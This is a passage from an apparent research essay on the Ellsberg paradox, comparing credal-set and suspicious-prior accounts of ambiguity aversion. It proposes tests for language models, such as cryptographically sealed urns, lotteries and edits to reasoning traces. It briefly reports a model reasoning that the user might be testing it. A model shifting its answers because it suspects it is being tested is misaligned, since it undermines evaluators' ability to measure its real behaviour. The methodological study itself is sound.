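| Maxmin, 20% contaminated prior | 0.267 | 0.533 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sharp prior, 20% chance of sabotage | 0.267 | 0.533 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Alpha-maxmin, 60% contaminated prior, α = 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sharp prior, $2 deducted for complexity | 0.233 | 0.567 | 0.2 | 0 |
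| Gives 0.5 for every bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With two equally likely colours, the maxmin agent and the alpha-maxmin agent would both have matching probabilities of 0.40. With three colours, an observer can tell them apart because the insensitivity index, a, is 0.2 for the maxmin agent and 0.6 for the alpha-maxmin agent. If the credal set is a contaminated prior, a is the weight the agent allows for other distributions, and the other index, b, equals a × (2α − 1), where α measures the agent's caution. An observer who accepts the alpha-maxmin model can therefore calculate both the width of the set and the agent's caution from a and b, but not from the two matching probabilities.

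A suspicious agent with one prior can also match the alpha-maxmin agent's choices. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody will make it lose and a 20% chance that somebody will make it win, and otherwise trusts the draw. It then puts its chance of winning at 0.4 times the original probability, plus 0.2, which gives the same six matching probabilities and the same indices as the alpha-maxmin agent. This belief is less natural than a belief in plain sabotage, since the agent has to expect both a cheat and a benefactor, but it is consistent with the choices.

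A result of b = 0.2 and a = 0 would be more informative because it would rule out both the 20% contaminated prior and the 20% chance of sabotage, which require the indices to be equal. The agent that deducts $2 for complexity fits this result, because with a $20 prize the deduction lowers every matching probability by 0.1. A maxmin agent that lets the probability of each colour vary by 0.1 either side of 1/3 also fits, since its worst case is 0.233 for one colour and 0.567 for two. Changing the prize would separate these two agents. At $200, the deduction lowers each matching probability by only 0.01 and b falls to 0.02, while the maxmin agent's indices stay the same.

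High insensitivity can also mean that the subject has not understood the bets. Li (2017), who adapted the method to measure attitudes to ambiguity among poor rural and rich urban adolescents in China, describes insensitivity as a measure of how well people understand an ambiguous situation. A model that answers "50%" to all six questions because it does not know the mix has no aversion and an insensitivity of 1. A model with some of this tendency could have an a of 0.2 without holding a credal set or expecting sabotage. Asking the model to match bets on a three-colour urn whose mix is stated would help to check for this, because any mistakes it makes there have nothing to do with ambiguity.

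A language model can complete one full set of matching probabilities in only 42 choices, because seven choices, each halving the remaining range, locate a matching probability to within one percentage point. Small errors affect insensitivity (a) more than aversion (b), because the formula for a multiplies the difference between the averages by three. If random variation gives each matching probability a standard error of 0.02, the standard error is about 0.016 for b but 0.05 for a. To distinguish an a of 0.2 from zero, an experimenter would need to repeat the questions, vary their wording and order, and report how much the answers changed.

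## Removing the chance to rig the urn

Once cheating becomes impossible, the price that an agent with one suspicious prior puts on the unknown urn should rise from $8 to $10, while the price from a maxmin agent with a set of priors should stay at $8. Several experimenters have tried to rule out cheating in studies with people, by changing who fills the urn or by keeping it in plain view.

### Fillers who win or lose with the bettor

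Dominiak and Duersch ran their urn game with 104 bettors in Heidelberg. The urn held 10 red balls and 20 that were each black or yellow. Each bettor made both of Ellsberg's choices and earned €4 for each bet that won. In two of the three versions, another participant had already filled the urn. A friendly filler earned whatever the bettor won, and a hostile filler started with €12 and lost whatever the bettor won. In the third version, the experimenters filled the urn and did not say how.

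| Who filled the urn | Bettors | Took the known odds both times |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly participant | 31 | 22.6% |
| Hostile participant | 33 | 48.5% |
| Experimenters | 40 | 57.5% |

The friendly version differs from each of the others by more than chance would easily produce (p = 0.039 against the hostile filler and 0.004 against the experimenters). The 57.5% is close to the median of 59% that *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) gives for the survey of 39 experiments mentioned earlier. All bettors had the same information about the number of balls, so a maxmin agent with a fixed set of priors would have chosen the same way in all three versions. Dominiak and Duersch conclude that people treat the standard experiment as a game against the experimenter.

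The friendly version removed the motive to cheat, but it also gave the filler and the bettor a reason to coordinate. A friendly filler does best by using only one colour and hoping that the bettor guesses it. If the urn holds 20 black balls and no yellow ones, a bettor who takes black and then "black or yellow" expects €5.33, against €4 for the known odds. If the 20 balls are all yellow, the same bets are worth only €2.67. Many participants tried to coordinate in this way, with little success. Among those who tried, 62.5% of the bettors favoured black, but only 52.9% of the fillers used black balls. So some bettors may have left the known odds because they saw a chance to gain, and we can't tell how many did so because they had stopped worrying about a rigged urn.

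A person paid a flat fee to fill the urn would have had no motive to cheat and no reason to coordinate. Chen's experiment comes closest to this. The people whose choices set the odds earned the same whatever happened, and most participants preferred the unknown odds.

The idea that bettors saw their two choices as one game also has a problem. A bettor who takes black and then "red or yellow" expects €4 whatever the mix, because each extra black ball helps the first bet exactly as much as it hurts the second. This pair is as safe from a hostile filler as the known odds are, yet across the three versions only 8.7% of bettors chose it, while 44.2% chose the known odds. Dominiak and Duersch show that the unknown pair drops out of the equilibrium if the filler is not neutral about risk, but it seems more likely that bettors judged each bet on its own than that many of them worked this out.

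Seven of the 31 bettors with a friendly filler still took the known odds both times. Fear that the filler had rigged the urn cannot explain their choices. With so few people, the true share of such bettors could be between about 10% and 41%.

Kühberger and Perner asked a similar question in 2003, using an imaginary two-colour urn filled by someone who played either with the subject or against them. Dominiak and Duersch describe the 2003 data as broadly in line with their analysis.

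### Urns in plain view

Experimenters can also let the subject name the winning colour, which protects against an urn stacked in advance. Eichberger, Oechssler and Schnedler (2012), in *How do people cope with an ambiguous situation when it becomes even more ambiguous?*, combined this with bags that stayed on display. Their 119 economics students could check the contents afterwards, and some did. Each bag held 40 marbles in two colours, evenly split in one bag and in unknown proportion in the other. Students picked a bag and a colour, or said they were indifferent, and received €3 if the colour came up and €1 if it did not. About two thirds preferred the bag with the known split.

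That is at least as much avoidance as experimenters usually find, in a setting with little room for cheating. Alone, it would be strong evidence for a set of priors, but another question in the same experiment weakens it. In that question, a coin toss after the choice decided whether a matching or a non-matching marble would pay the €3. Both bags then give exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever they contain and whoever filled them. A maxmin agent should therefore be indifferent, and so should anyone who worries only about a stacked bag. Most students still strictly preferred the known bag. Some of them may have distrusted the coin, but a habit of choosing known quantities seems more likely, and the same habit could account for part of the two thirds.

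Subjects can also learn a version of the argument for naming the colour. If the urn holds n red balls out of 100 and you are equally likely to name either colour, your chance of winning is ½ × n/100 + ½ × (100 − n)/100 = ½. Whoever fills the urn can't lower that chance without knowing which colour you will name. *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* found that people still avoided the unknown urn after learning about the paradox, though less than before.

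In *Measuring higher order ambiguity preferences*, 199 students could swap the winning colour if they thought the experimenter had put too few winning cards in the deck. They did so in 21% of their choices. The study takes this as a sign that they were not especially suspicious, and it still found ambiguity aversion. But swapping colours only helps against a deck stacked in advance, so a student who feared a trick during the draw had no reason to swap.

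Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2008), in *The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity*, replaced the urn with a bingo blower, a glass-sided box about three feet high in which a fan keeps table-tennis balls moving. Subjects could walk up to it at any time. They could see all the balls but could not count every colour, except in the version with only 10 balls, and the machine expelled one ball through a transparent tube. There would also have been little point in rigging the mix of colours, because each of the 48 subjects answered 162 questions, the prizes of £100, £10 and −£10 moved among the three colours from question to question, and a random draw picked the question that counted.

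The blower makes suspicion implausible, but the results are limited evidence about whether people hold a set of priors. Hey and colleagues fitted twelve decision rules to each person's choices. In the 2008 version, a form of prospect theory and a noisy form of expected utility did best, and the maxmin rule was almost level with ordinary expected utility. The published version, *The descriptive and predictive adequacy of theories of decision making under uncertainty/ambiguity* (Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti, 2010), reported that the maxmin, maxmax and alpha models did best overall. Maxmax, which values a bet by its best case, is the opposite of cautious. Nobody in the experiment faced an opaque urn with the same balls, so it can't show how much avoidance the glass removed.

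### The disclosure trap

An experimenter who explains how the mix was chosen could mistake a maxmin agent for a suspicious one, because the explanation can end the avoidance in both. Suppose the agent hears that a computer chose the number of red balls, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. A suspicious agent that believes this has no reason to fear a stacked urn, and if it also trusts the draw, its price rises from $8 to $10. The maxmin agent's price also rises to $10, because it now has a single distribution, on which the chance of red is 0.5.

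Hey and colleagues make this point about a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, which used four boxes of ten chips. The first box held five red chips and five black, and the second an unknown mix. For the third, a ticket drawn from eleven, numbered 0 to 10, set the number of red chips. For the fourth, the ticket was numbered either 0 or 10. The odds for the last two boxes can be calculated and are even, though subjects may not know how to calculate them, so only the second box is ambiguous in Ellsberg's sense. Hey and colleagues chose the blower partly because an experimenter with an ordinary urn has to decide what to say when a subject asks how it was filled.

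With a language model, a single phrase could cause this problem. A model given the sentence "we filled the urn at random" will probably assume that every mix was equally likely. The smooth agent from earlier is a partial exception. If it is told that a fair coin decided between 20 and 80 red balls, and it treats the coin like its own uncertainty about the urn, it will still pay only $8.

The prompt can describe the people who filled the urn without describing how they settled on the mix. It can specify who chose the mix, when, what they knew and what they stood to gain. For instance, a clerk on a fixed fee, who did not know what the balls were for, wrote down a number of red balls between 0 and 100. This removes the clerk's motive to rig the urn without giving the probability of any number. The agent may still infer something from the description, perhaps that clerks like round numbers, so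 the same clerk should appear in the prompts with and without the safeguards. Any change in the agent's choices then comes from the safeguards.

### A sealed urn for an AI system

A model cannot walk around a glass box to inspect it. It could watch a video of one, but it might count the balls frame by frame, and it has no more reason to trust a video than a written description. A cryptographic commitment serves the same purpose as the glass box, but in text. Like a sealed envelope left on a table, it fixes a message now and keeps it secret until later.

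The experimenter writes out the message, adds a long string of random characters, and runs the text through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint under a good hash function, so once the fingerprint is public, the experimenter can't change the message. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text either. The random characters are needed because there are only 101 possible mixes. Without them, an agent that could run code might compute the fingerprint of a plain statement of each mix, find the one that matched, and learn what the urn held.

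The full procedure has seven steps.

1. The clerk chooses the mix, and the experimenter lists the colours of 100 numbered balls in a scrambled order.
2. The experimenter publishes the fingerprint of that list, with a date that others can check.
3. The experimenter names two future draws of a public lottery, states how each will be used, and promises to offer the bet whatever the first one shows.
4. The first lottery draw sets the winning colour, for example red if the number is odd and black if it is even.
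5. The agent chooses between the unknown urn and a known urn with the same $20 prize.
6. The second lottery draw picks the number of the ball.
7. The experimenter publishes the list and the random characters, and anybody can recompute the fingerprint.

Each safeguard deals with a different way of cheating.

| Suspicion | What blocks it | What the agent must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The filler left out my colour | The lottery sets the colour after the list is fixed | The lottery, and the date on the fingerprint |
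| Someone changes the balls after I choose | The fingerprint | The hash function, and that someone will check |
| I get the offer only when my colour is scarce | The promise to make the offer in every case | That there are no hidden rounds |
| Someone picks a losing ball | The second lottery draw | The lottery |

The third row is easy to overlook. An experimenter who knows that the urn holds 40 red balls and 60 black ones could wait for the first lottery draw and offer the bet only if red won. The agent's chance of winning would then be 0.4 and the bet would be worth $8, even though nobody had tampered with the urn or the lottery.

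The known urn should go through the same steps, with its own fingerprint and the same lottery number for the ball, so that distrust of the lottery counts against both urns. It should also have slightly worse odds, to rule out ties. If its colours differ from the unknown urn's, as in the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, it can hold 45 winning white balls and 55 losing blue ones. A bet on it is then worth $9 whichever colour the lottery picks for the unknown urn.

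| Agent | Unknown urn, no seal: red / black | Unknown urn, sealed: red / black | Known urn | Choice once sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, 0.4 to 0.6 | $8 / $8 | $8 / $8 | $9 | Known for both colours |
| Fixed prior, P(red) = 0.4 | $8 / $12 | $8 / $12 | $9 | Known for red, unknown for black |
| 20% suspicion, trusts the seal | $8 / $8 | $10 / $10 | $9 | Unknown for both colours |
| 20% suspicion, falls to 5% | $8 / $8 | $9.50 / $9.50 | $9 | Unknown for both colours |

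The sealed prices for the maxmin agent assume that it judges the bet after the lottery has set the colour; an agent that settled its plan beforehand could treat that draw as a hedge. (The prices without a seal assume that someone could interfere with the unknown urn only.)

If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the second lottery number is a fake that makes it lose, the unknown urn is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8 and the known urn 0.8 × $9 = $7.20, so it still takes the unknown urn. A fear that nobody will pay the winners has the same effect. Distrust of the fingerprint is more serious because it affects the two urns differently. If the experimenter could change both lists, changing the known urn would break the promise of 45 white balls, but changing the unknown urn would contradict nothing the agent had heard. The agent would prefer the known urn for this reason alone only if it put the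 chance of a switch above 10%.

If the agent stops avoiding the urn under the seal, and the clerk's part in the story has stayed the same, suspicion probably caused the avoidance. If the agent still avoids the urn, it may hold a set of priors, or it may have ignored, misunderstood or disbelieved the seal.

A control can help test whether suspicion explains the avoidance. The experimenter tells the agent that an urn holds exactly 50 winning balls, but that a dealer who keeps the $20 whenever the agent loses will draw the ball out of sight. The experimenter then offers the same urn with the ball chosen by lottery from a sealed list. The agent knows the mix in both cases. If it pays $8 for the first bet and $10 for the second, it understands that the seal prevents rigging and trusts it. If that agent still avoids the unknown urn when the draw is sealed, suspicion is a poor explanation. If an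 agent pays the same for both bets, we can learn little about suspicion from how it treats the unknown urn.

The seal might also remove only part of the discount. If an agent's matching probability rises from 0.40 to 0.46, the kinds of suspicion that the seal blocks accounted for 0.06 of the original 0.10 gap. The other 0.04 could be ambiguity aversion or leftover distrust, and the control gives some idea of how large that distrust is.

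Repeating the experiment brings back the disclosure trap. An agent will trust the seal more if it has seen earlier lists match their fingerprints, but those lists also show the mixes the clerk tends to choose. After twenty lists with between 45 and 55 red balls, a maxmin agent might narrow its range and raise its price, and a suspicious agent would also raise its price as it gained confidence. It would be safer to build trust with commitments to something unrelated, such as the text of a poem, and keep the earlier mixes out of the conversation.

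### Whether a model believes the prompt

The students in Eichberger and colleagues' experiment could see the bags, but a model without tools has only the experimenter's word that the fingerprint, the lottery and the clerk exist. An experimenter willing to swap the balls would probably also be willing to make up a fingerprint, so for such a model the seal is another claim from someone it may have reason to distrust. A model that can search the web and run code can look up when the fingerprint appeared, check the lottery result and, after the bet, recompute the fingerprint itself. A test with tools is therefore a better test of suspicion, provided that the urn and the lottery really exist.

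A model may also take the whole prompt as a story or an exam question. It would then have no view about whether anybody will cheat, because there is no urn to tamper with. It could still reasonably be suspicious of the question, because developers and researchers often give models trick questions. In *Sparks of Rationality*, an unmodified Qwen3-8B returned several times, while reasoning about a plain choice between $20 and $30, to the idea that the user might be testing it. This suspicion does not make red any less likely. It could still push a model towards the known urn if the model thought that this was the expected answer, and sealing the urn would not remove the suspicion.

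An experimenter could save $20 by rigging the urn against a person, but saves nothing when a chatbot loses an imaginary bet. A model that avoided the urn out of suspicion would therefore most likely be following a habit picked up from human writing, and it might avoid even a sealed urn.

An experimenter could make the stakes matter within a task. Suppose that a model has to finish a job using a paid search tool and can bet for 20 extra searches. Another copy of the model fills the urn. Depending on the condition, this second copy gets the extra searches if the first wins, gets them if the first loses, or gets a fixed number either way. This would repeat the Heidelberg experiment with the neutral filler that it lacked, and it would be cheap to run thousands of times. The experimenter should first check that the searches affect the model's choices, for instance by testing whether it gives up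 something else in the task to get them. The model's preference for finishing the job may come from its instructions, but that is enough for the filler to have a stake in the bet.

### What the model says about the odds

A more direct method is to ask the agent questions that separate the colour of the ball from the outcome of the bet. In separate conversations, the experimenter asks for the chance that the ball will be red when nobody has bet, the chance of winning after a bet on red, and the chance of winning after a bet on black. Without a seal, the agent with a 20% suspicion should answer 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. With a seal it trusts, it should answer 0.5 each time. The agent with a fixed prior should answer 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 with or without a seal. A maxmin agent should say that each chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and if the experimenter insists on one number, it might well answer 0.5 each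 time.

Researchers have made comparisons like this with people. *Pessimistic outcome expectancy does not explain ambiguity aversion in decision-making under uncertainty* used two similar card tasks with the same participants, one in which they decided whether to bet and one that measured what outcome they expected. The paper reports that pessimistic expectations did not explain the participants' aversion to ambiguity. Dominiak and Duersch gave their subjects a ten-item optimism questionnaire, and the scores did not predict who took the known odds. But general optimism is very different from a belief that a particular urn is rigged, so this result counts only against pessimism as a trait.

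Stated probabilities are weaker evidence about a model because its choices may not match them. They become more informative if they change along with the choices. Suppose a model puts the chance of tampering at 20% without a seal and near zero with one, and its matching probability rises from 0.40 to 0.50 when the seal is added. A fixed habit would not produce that pattern, and the maxmin rule gives no reason to expect it. If the stated chance of tampering falls but the model keeps avoiding the urn, either its answers have little to do with its choices or it avoids the urn for a reason other than tampering.

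Reasoning traces, the text that some models write before answering, can contain unprompted suspicion. In an example from *Sparks of Rationality*, the researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards anger and gave it the same choice between $20 and $30. Its trace raised the possibility that this was "a trick question where B is a trap" (B was the $30). The model found no reason to think so and chose the $30.

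This trace is almost no evidence about urns. The question involved no urn, odds or opponent, and the suspicious thought did not change the answer. The researchers had also altered the model, and they included the trace to illustrate how steering changes a model's tone. In another trace in the paper, the same model is steered towards fear and given a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. That trace includes the worry "What if I can't get the money tomorrow?", which is closer to distrust of the person making the offer. But a fear of not being paid would lower the value of both urns equally.

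Traces would become useful in large numbers. An experimenter could collect several hundred from an unmodified model, half with the seal and half without, and have readers who don't know which is which mark every mention of cheating. If suspicion drives the choice, mentions should be common without the seal and rare with it, and the model should choose the known urn more often in runs that mention cheating. The stated reason might still play no part in the decision. To check, the experimenter can delete the sentence about cheating from a trace, let the model continue from there, and see whether it now chooses the unknown urn. Inserting a worry about a rigged draw into a trace that had none would show whether such a thought can change the choice at all. A model might also be suspicious without writing it down, so the absence of such sentences would be weaker evidence than their presence.

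## Coin flips and observed draws

Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist, argued in 1961 that a coin can turn the unknown urn into an even bet. The bettor tosses a fair coin, then bets on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whichever colour is drawn, the coin had a 1/2 chance of picking it, so with a $20 prize the bet is worth $10 and there is no reason to pay extra for the known urn. Ellsberg's article, published alongside Raiffa's comment, reported that Raiffa himself was drawn to the known urn and felt guilty about it.

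### What the toss is worth

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that Ellsberg fixed the winning colour whenever he asked people to choose between the urns, so they could not use a coin to choose a colour. Saito also objects that someone who slightly prefers red may refuse to follow the coin when it points to black. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, describe a worse version of this problem, in which an ambiguity-averse person will want to toss again after the coin lands because they again face a bet with unknown odds. An experimenter can prevent this by placing the bet for them.

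Saito's other objection is that Raiffa's calculation starts from the colour of the ball, and starting from the coin gives a different answer. Heads leaves the agent with a bet on red from an urn of unknown mix, and tails leaves it with a bet on black. A maxmin agent with a range from 0.4 to 0.6 values each bet at $8, so the toss is also worth $8. Saito considers both calculations legitimate, and his model allows for agents whose valuations fall between the two. If δ is the weight an agent gives to the coin as a hedge, the toss is worth δ × $10 + (1 − δ) × $8, which is $9 when δ is 1/2.

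Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) point out in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* that the order of the toss and the draw makes no difference in itself to an agent that maximises expected utility. But the order can change what a cheat can do. If nobody can touch the urn or the draw after the coin lands, the suspicious agent values the toss at $10. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will look at the coin and then swap the ball, it values the toss at 20% less, or $8.

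| Procedure | Suspicious agent | Maxmin agent, coin counts as a hedge | Maxmin agent, judges heads and tails separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, then an unsealed draw | $8 | $10 | $8 |
| Coin, then a draw from a sealed urn that nobody can influence | $10 | $10 | $8 |
| Ball on display, then the coin | $10 | $10 | $10 |

When the ball is already on display, only the coin flip is still random, so all three agents agree. With a seal, a price of $8 suggests a maxmin agent that judges heads and tails separately, while a price of $10 is consistent with either of the other two. Without a seal, a price of $10 rules out a fear of tampering, but an agent that fears somebody stacked the urn in advance could still pay $10, because whoever filled the urn could not have known how the coin would land. The coin therefore distinguishes a set of priors from one suspicious prior only if the experimenter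 controls the timing and already knows how the agent views randomising.

Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, propose an agent that is harder to tell apart from a suspicious one. It acts as though nature settles part of the uncertainty before the agent moves and the rest afterwards, and a coin protects it only against the earlier part. This agent may value the toss at $10 if someone fills the urn before the toss, and at $8 if someone fills it afterwards. A suspicious agent could do the same. To tell them apart, the experimenter can hide the result of the toss from whoever fills the urn. That should reassure the suspicious agent, but an agent that imagines a hostile nature has no reason to think that nature cannot see the coin.

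### A winning colour set by lottery

The sealed-urn protocol already includes a coin toss, because a public lottery sets the winning colour after the experimenter has fixed the mix. Before the lottery, a maxmin agent can consider a plan to take the unknown urn whichever colour wins. This plan wins half the time for any mix, so it is worth $10, while the known urn, with its 45 winning balls, is worth $9. An agent that makes this plan and keeps to it will take the unknown urn, and so will a suspicious agent that trusts the seal.

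If an agent understands the seal and still avoids the urn for both colours, that is good evidence of ambiguity aversion, because the agent has also passed up a hedge. If it stops avoiding the urn, suspicion may have caused the earlier avoidance. But stopping is only weak evidence against a credal set, because a maxmin agent that plans ahead would also stop.

The experimenter can learn more by varying when the agent chooses. In half of the conversations, the agent commits to a plan before the lottery. In the other half, the experimenter announces the winning colour and then asks for a choice. A suspicious agent that trusts the seal takes the unknown urn in both cases. A maxmin agent that uses the lottery as a hedge when it plans, but judges the bet afresh once it knows the colour, takes the unknown urn before the lottery and the known urn after it.

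### Explaining the coin to people

Kuzmics and colleagues tested how people respond to Raiffa's argument by asking 364 students to make one choice each for a chance at a $10 prize. As in the one-choice test with 49 winning balls, the students could bet on white from a known urn, or on green or yellow from an unknown one. Some could also let a coin toss decide, betting on green for heads and yellow for tails. Another participant drew the balls and showed them before tossing the coin.

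Some students watched short videos before choosing. One video started with the ball and showed that the coin bet wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow. The other started with the coin and showed that the chance of winning is unknown whether it lands heads or tails. Saito describes the same two ways of valuing the toss. Students who were not offered the coin bet heard about an imaginary coin instead.

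| Videos | White, no coin bet on offer | White, coin bet on offer | Coin bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Starting from the ball | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Starting from the coin | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many students had not fully understood the standard description, because the videos changed their choices without adding anything that affected the payoffs. After both videos, 58% chose white when there was no coin bet and 23% when there was one, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. They take this as support for ambiguity models, which allow choosing white without the coin bet but not with it.

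The same difference is also consistent with suspicion. A student who sees a 20% chance of a rigged draw gives a bet on either green or yellow a 0.4 chance of winning, which is worse than white. Tossing a coin after everyone has seen the ball raises that chance to 0.5, which is better than white. Neither explanation accounts for the 23% who still chose white if they trusted the coin, but its advantage was so small that a student who saw a little over a 2% chance of a rigged toss would have reason to reject it.

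How a language model treats randomising may be just as easy to shift. The model might treat the coin flip as a hedge if the prompt explains it starting from the ball, but not if the explanation starts from the coin. An experimenter should try both explanations before deciding which kind of agent the model is.

### When one random question counts

Experimenters often ask many questions and pay for one picked at random. The random pick can work like Raiffa's coin. If a fair coin decides which of two questions counts, someone who bets on red from the unknown urn in one and on black in the other wins half the time.

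In *Randomize at Your Own Risk* (2022), Baillon, Halevy and Li measured how much ambiguity aversion this can hide. They used two bags of two chips, one holding a red and a blue chip and the other an unknown mix. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, which ruled out ties. When subjects picked their own colour and made a single choice, 50% took the known bag. Other subjects chose a bag for a bet on each colour, and a die decided which choice counted. When the die was rolled before the chips were drawn, with its result hidden in an envelope, only 28.7% took the known bag both times. When it was rolled afterwards, 25.3% did.

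Suspicion does not explain this drop well. An agent that fears a rigged draw should be just as wary of the unknown bag when another question might count instead. It could be less wary if the chips were drawn before the die was rolled, but the order made almost no difference. A maxmin agent that treats the random choice of question as a hedge would take the unknown bag in either order, and Baillon and colleagues estimate that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects behaved this way.

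The researchers acknowledge that these subjects may have been following a simple rule of thumb instead of hedging. Some of the drop may also be noise, since a careless subject is less likely to pick the known bag twice than once. If everyone had answered at random, the shares would have been 50% and 25%, close to what the researchers found, but the four possible pairs of answers would also have been equally common, and they were not.

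A follow-up with 215 subjects, which the pandemic cut short, found a smaller gap of about 11 percentage points (p = 0.093). It also tested whether people mentally toss a coin when they pick a colour. In one version, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after the subjects had sealed their choices in envelopes. On Ke and Zhang's account, a mental coin toss offers no protection against a bag filled later, so if subjects had been relying on one, they should have avoided the unknown bag more often in this version. The researchers found no sign that they did.

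Random payment may also have affected earlier experiments. Eliaz and Ortoleva drew a chip and then used dice to pick the question that counted, so their subjects could have hedged by betting on red in some questions and green in others. If some did, more subjects were averse to unknown odds than the 84% who chose the known colour over red and green. *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Saito, 2011) cites an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler in which only 6 of 35 ambiguity-averse subjects liked a coin toss that came before the draw. That experiment paid for every decision, and Baillon and colleagues note that this already gave a hedge to anyone who combined their bets.

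A language model that answers questions about red and black in one conversation can hedge in the same way, especially if the prompt says that only one answer will count. A maxmin model could choose the unknown urn for both colours, and its choices would then match those of an agent with a 50/50 prior. The matching-probability indices require dozens of choices, so collecting all of those choices in one context could make a model seem less averse to ambiguity than it is.

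Putting each question in a fresh conversation removes the hedge, but the model may again suspect that the experimenter offers a bet only on the scarcer colour. The single-choice version from Baillon and colleagues avoids both problems because each conversation contains one bet and the model names its own colour. But a choice of the unknown urn reveals little, since the model may just have a hunch about one colour. If its answers name red about half the time and it takes this into account, it could even treat its own sampling as a coin flip.

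### Two draws before the bet

In Kuzmics and colleagues' two-draw experiment with 27 students, a participant would draw two balls from the unknown urn before the bet, putting each one back. The students had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible result: two green balls, green then yellow, yellow then green, or two yellow balls. They could again bet on white, with its 49% chance, or on green or yellow from the unknown urn.

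Thirteen students planned to bet on green after two green balls, on yellow after two yellow balls, and on white after a mixed pair. Three planned to bet on white every time, and two had other plans that also used white for at least two of the four results. These 18 students were 67% of the 27 (95% confidence interval 46% to 83%).

None of the classical models of ambiguity aversion allows these plans, because in each case another plan does better for any urn that contains both colours. Suppose a student plans to bet on white after a mixed pair, and let x be the share of green balls. The chance of drawing green then yellow is x(1 − x), and so is the chance of drawing yellow then green, so the order of a mixed pair works like a fair coin flip. A student who bets on green after "green then yellow" and on yellow after "yellow then green" therefore wins half of these bets, compared with 49% for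 white. The maxmin rule, the smooth model and Bewley's unanimity rule all rank a plan higher if it is better for every mix.

This mistake loses little money, though. A mixed pair comes up at most half the time, and betting on white then lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, so with a $10 prize a student who makes only this mistake loses at most 5 cents on average. The hidden coin is also hard to spot. A maxmin agent that took every mix seriously would bet on the colour of one of the two balls, for example always the first one drawn. That wins at least half the time for any mix, for the same reason as the two-ball bet. Only three students did this.

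Even so, the students probably chose white for the same reason people choose the known urn in Ellsberg's problem. Of the 17 who planned to bet on white after either mixed pair, 15 said they would also have done so without seeing any draws. Only 2 of the 9 students whose plans were consistent with expected utility said this. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that the classical models are probably not the best explanation of people's choices in Ellsberg's problem either.

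A suspicious agent can choose the most popular plan. If it initially considers every mix equally likely, its probability of green is about 0.75 after two green balls and 0.5 after a mixed pair. A 20% chance that someone will turn the final draw against it lowers these to 0.6 and 0.4, so it bets on green after two green balls and on white after a mixed pair. Any suspicion between 2% and about 35% leads to the same plan. The argument against the classical models does not apply to this agent, because that argument assumes that the last ball is drawn in the same way as the first two. But a trick would have been difficult in practice, since a randomly chosen participant drew every ball in front of the group while looking away, and one draw settled everyone's bets.

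A maxmin agent could also arrive at this plan by answering each question as if the two draws had already happened. Kuzmics and colleagues reply that the students made only one choice, so the theory should apply to the plan as a whole. An experimenter could ask a language model for a full plan in some conversations and show it an actual pair of draws in others. A suspicious agent would choose white for a mixed pair in both kinds of conversation. A maxmin agent that optimises its whole plan would choose white only after seeing an actual mixed pair.

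### Ten draws, seven of them red

A longer sample can distinguish some agents that would otherwise give the same prices. Suppose a bystander draws ten balls from the unknown urn, putting each one back, while nobody has money at stake, and gets seven red and three black. Each agent then prices a $20 bet on each colour. Before the draws, all the agents in the table valued either bet at $8.

| Agent | Red | Black | Total |
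|---|---|---|---|
| 20% suspicion that the offered colour is missing from the urn | $13.33 | $6.67 | $20.00 |
| 20% suspicion of tampering after the bet | $10.67 | $5.33 | $16.00 |
| Maxmin, 20% contaminated prior | about $12.50 | about $5.70 | about $18.20 |
| Maxmin, each prior certain of one mix between 40 and 60 red balls | $8.00 | $8.00 | $16.00 |

Apart from their suspicions, both suspicious agents started by treating every mix as equally likely, so after seven reds in ten draws they give red a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 2/3 on an honest draw. The draws included both colours, so the first agent no longer suspects that one is missing. The agent that fears tampering still takes 20% off both prices, because a cheat had no reason to interfere when nobody was betting. If it had bet on red in all ten draws and won seven times, it could rule out a cheat who always interferes, but not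 one who was waiting for a larger bet.

The agent with the contaminated prior combines an 80% weight on "every mix is equally likely" with a 20% weight on any other distribution. After the draws, it updates each prior in its set by Bayes's rule. Before the draws, the worst prior for a bet on red put its 20% on an urn with no red balls, but the draws have ruled out that urn. The worst prior for that bet now puts its 20% on an urn that is half red, which gives red a probability of about 0.63. For a bet on black, the worst prior puts its 20% on an urn with about 83 red balls. The agent's range of probabilities has narrowed, and its total has risen to about $18.20.

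The agent in the last row learns nothing by updating each of its priors separately. Each prior is certain of one mix, and Bayes's rule cannot change a certainty, so the agent's range stays at 0.4 to 0.6 however many balls it sees. Its prices for the two colours add up to the same total as those of the agent that fears tampering, but its prices do not move apart.

Varying both the number of draws and the seal would distinguish the readings most clearly. After 1,000 draws with 700 red balls, the agent that fears tampering still has a total of $16, while the contaminated-prior agent has a total of more than $19. Sealing the final draw then removes the tampering discount but leaves the maxmin discount unchanged. A discount that shrinks with more draws but is unaffected by the seal therefore points to a credal set. If the discount instead persists through more draws and disappears with the seal,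 it points to suspicion of tampering. If neither changes it, the discount could come from a set of unshakeable priors or from habit.

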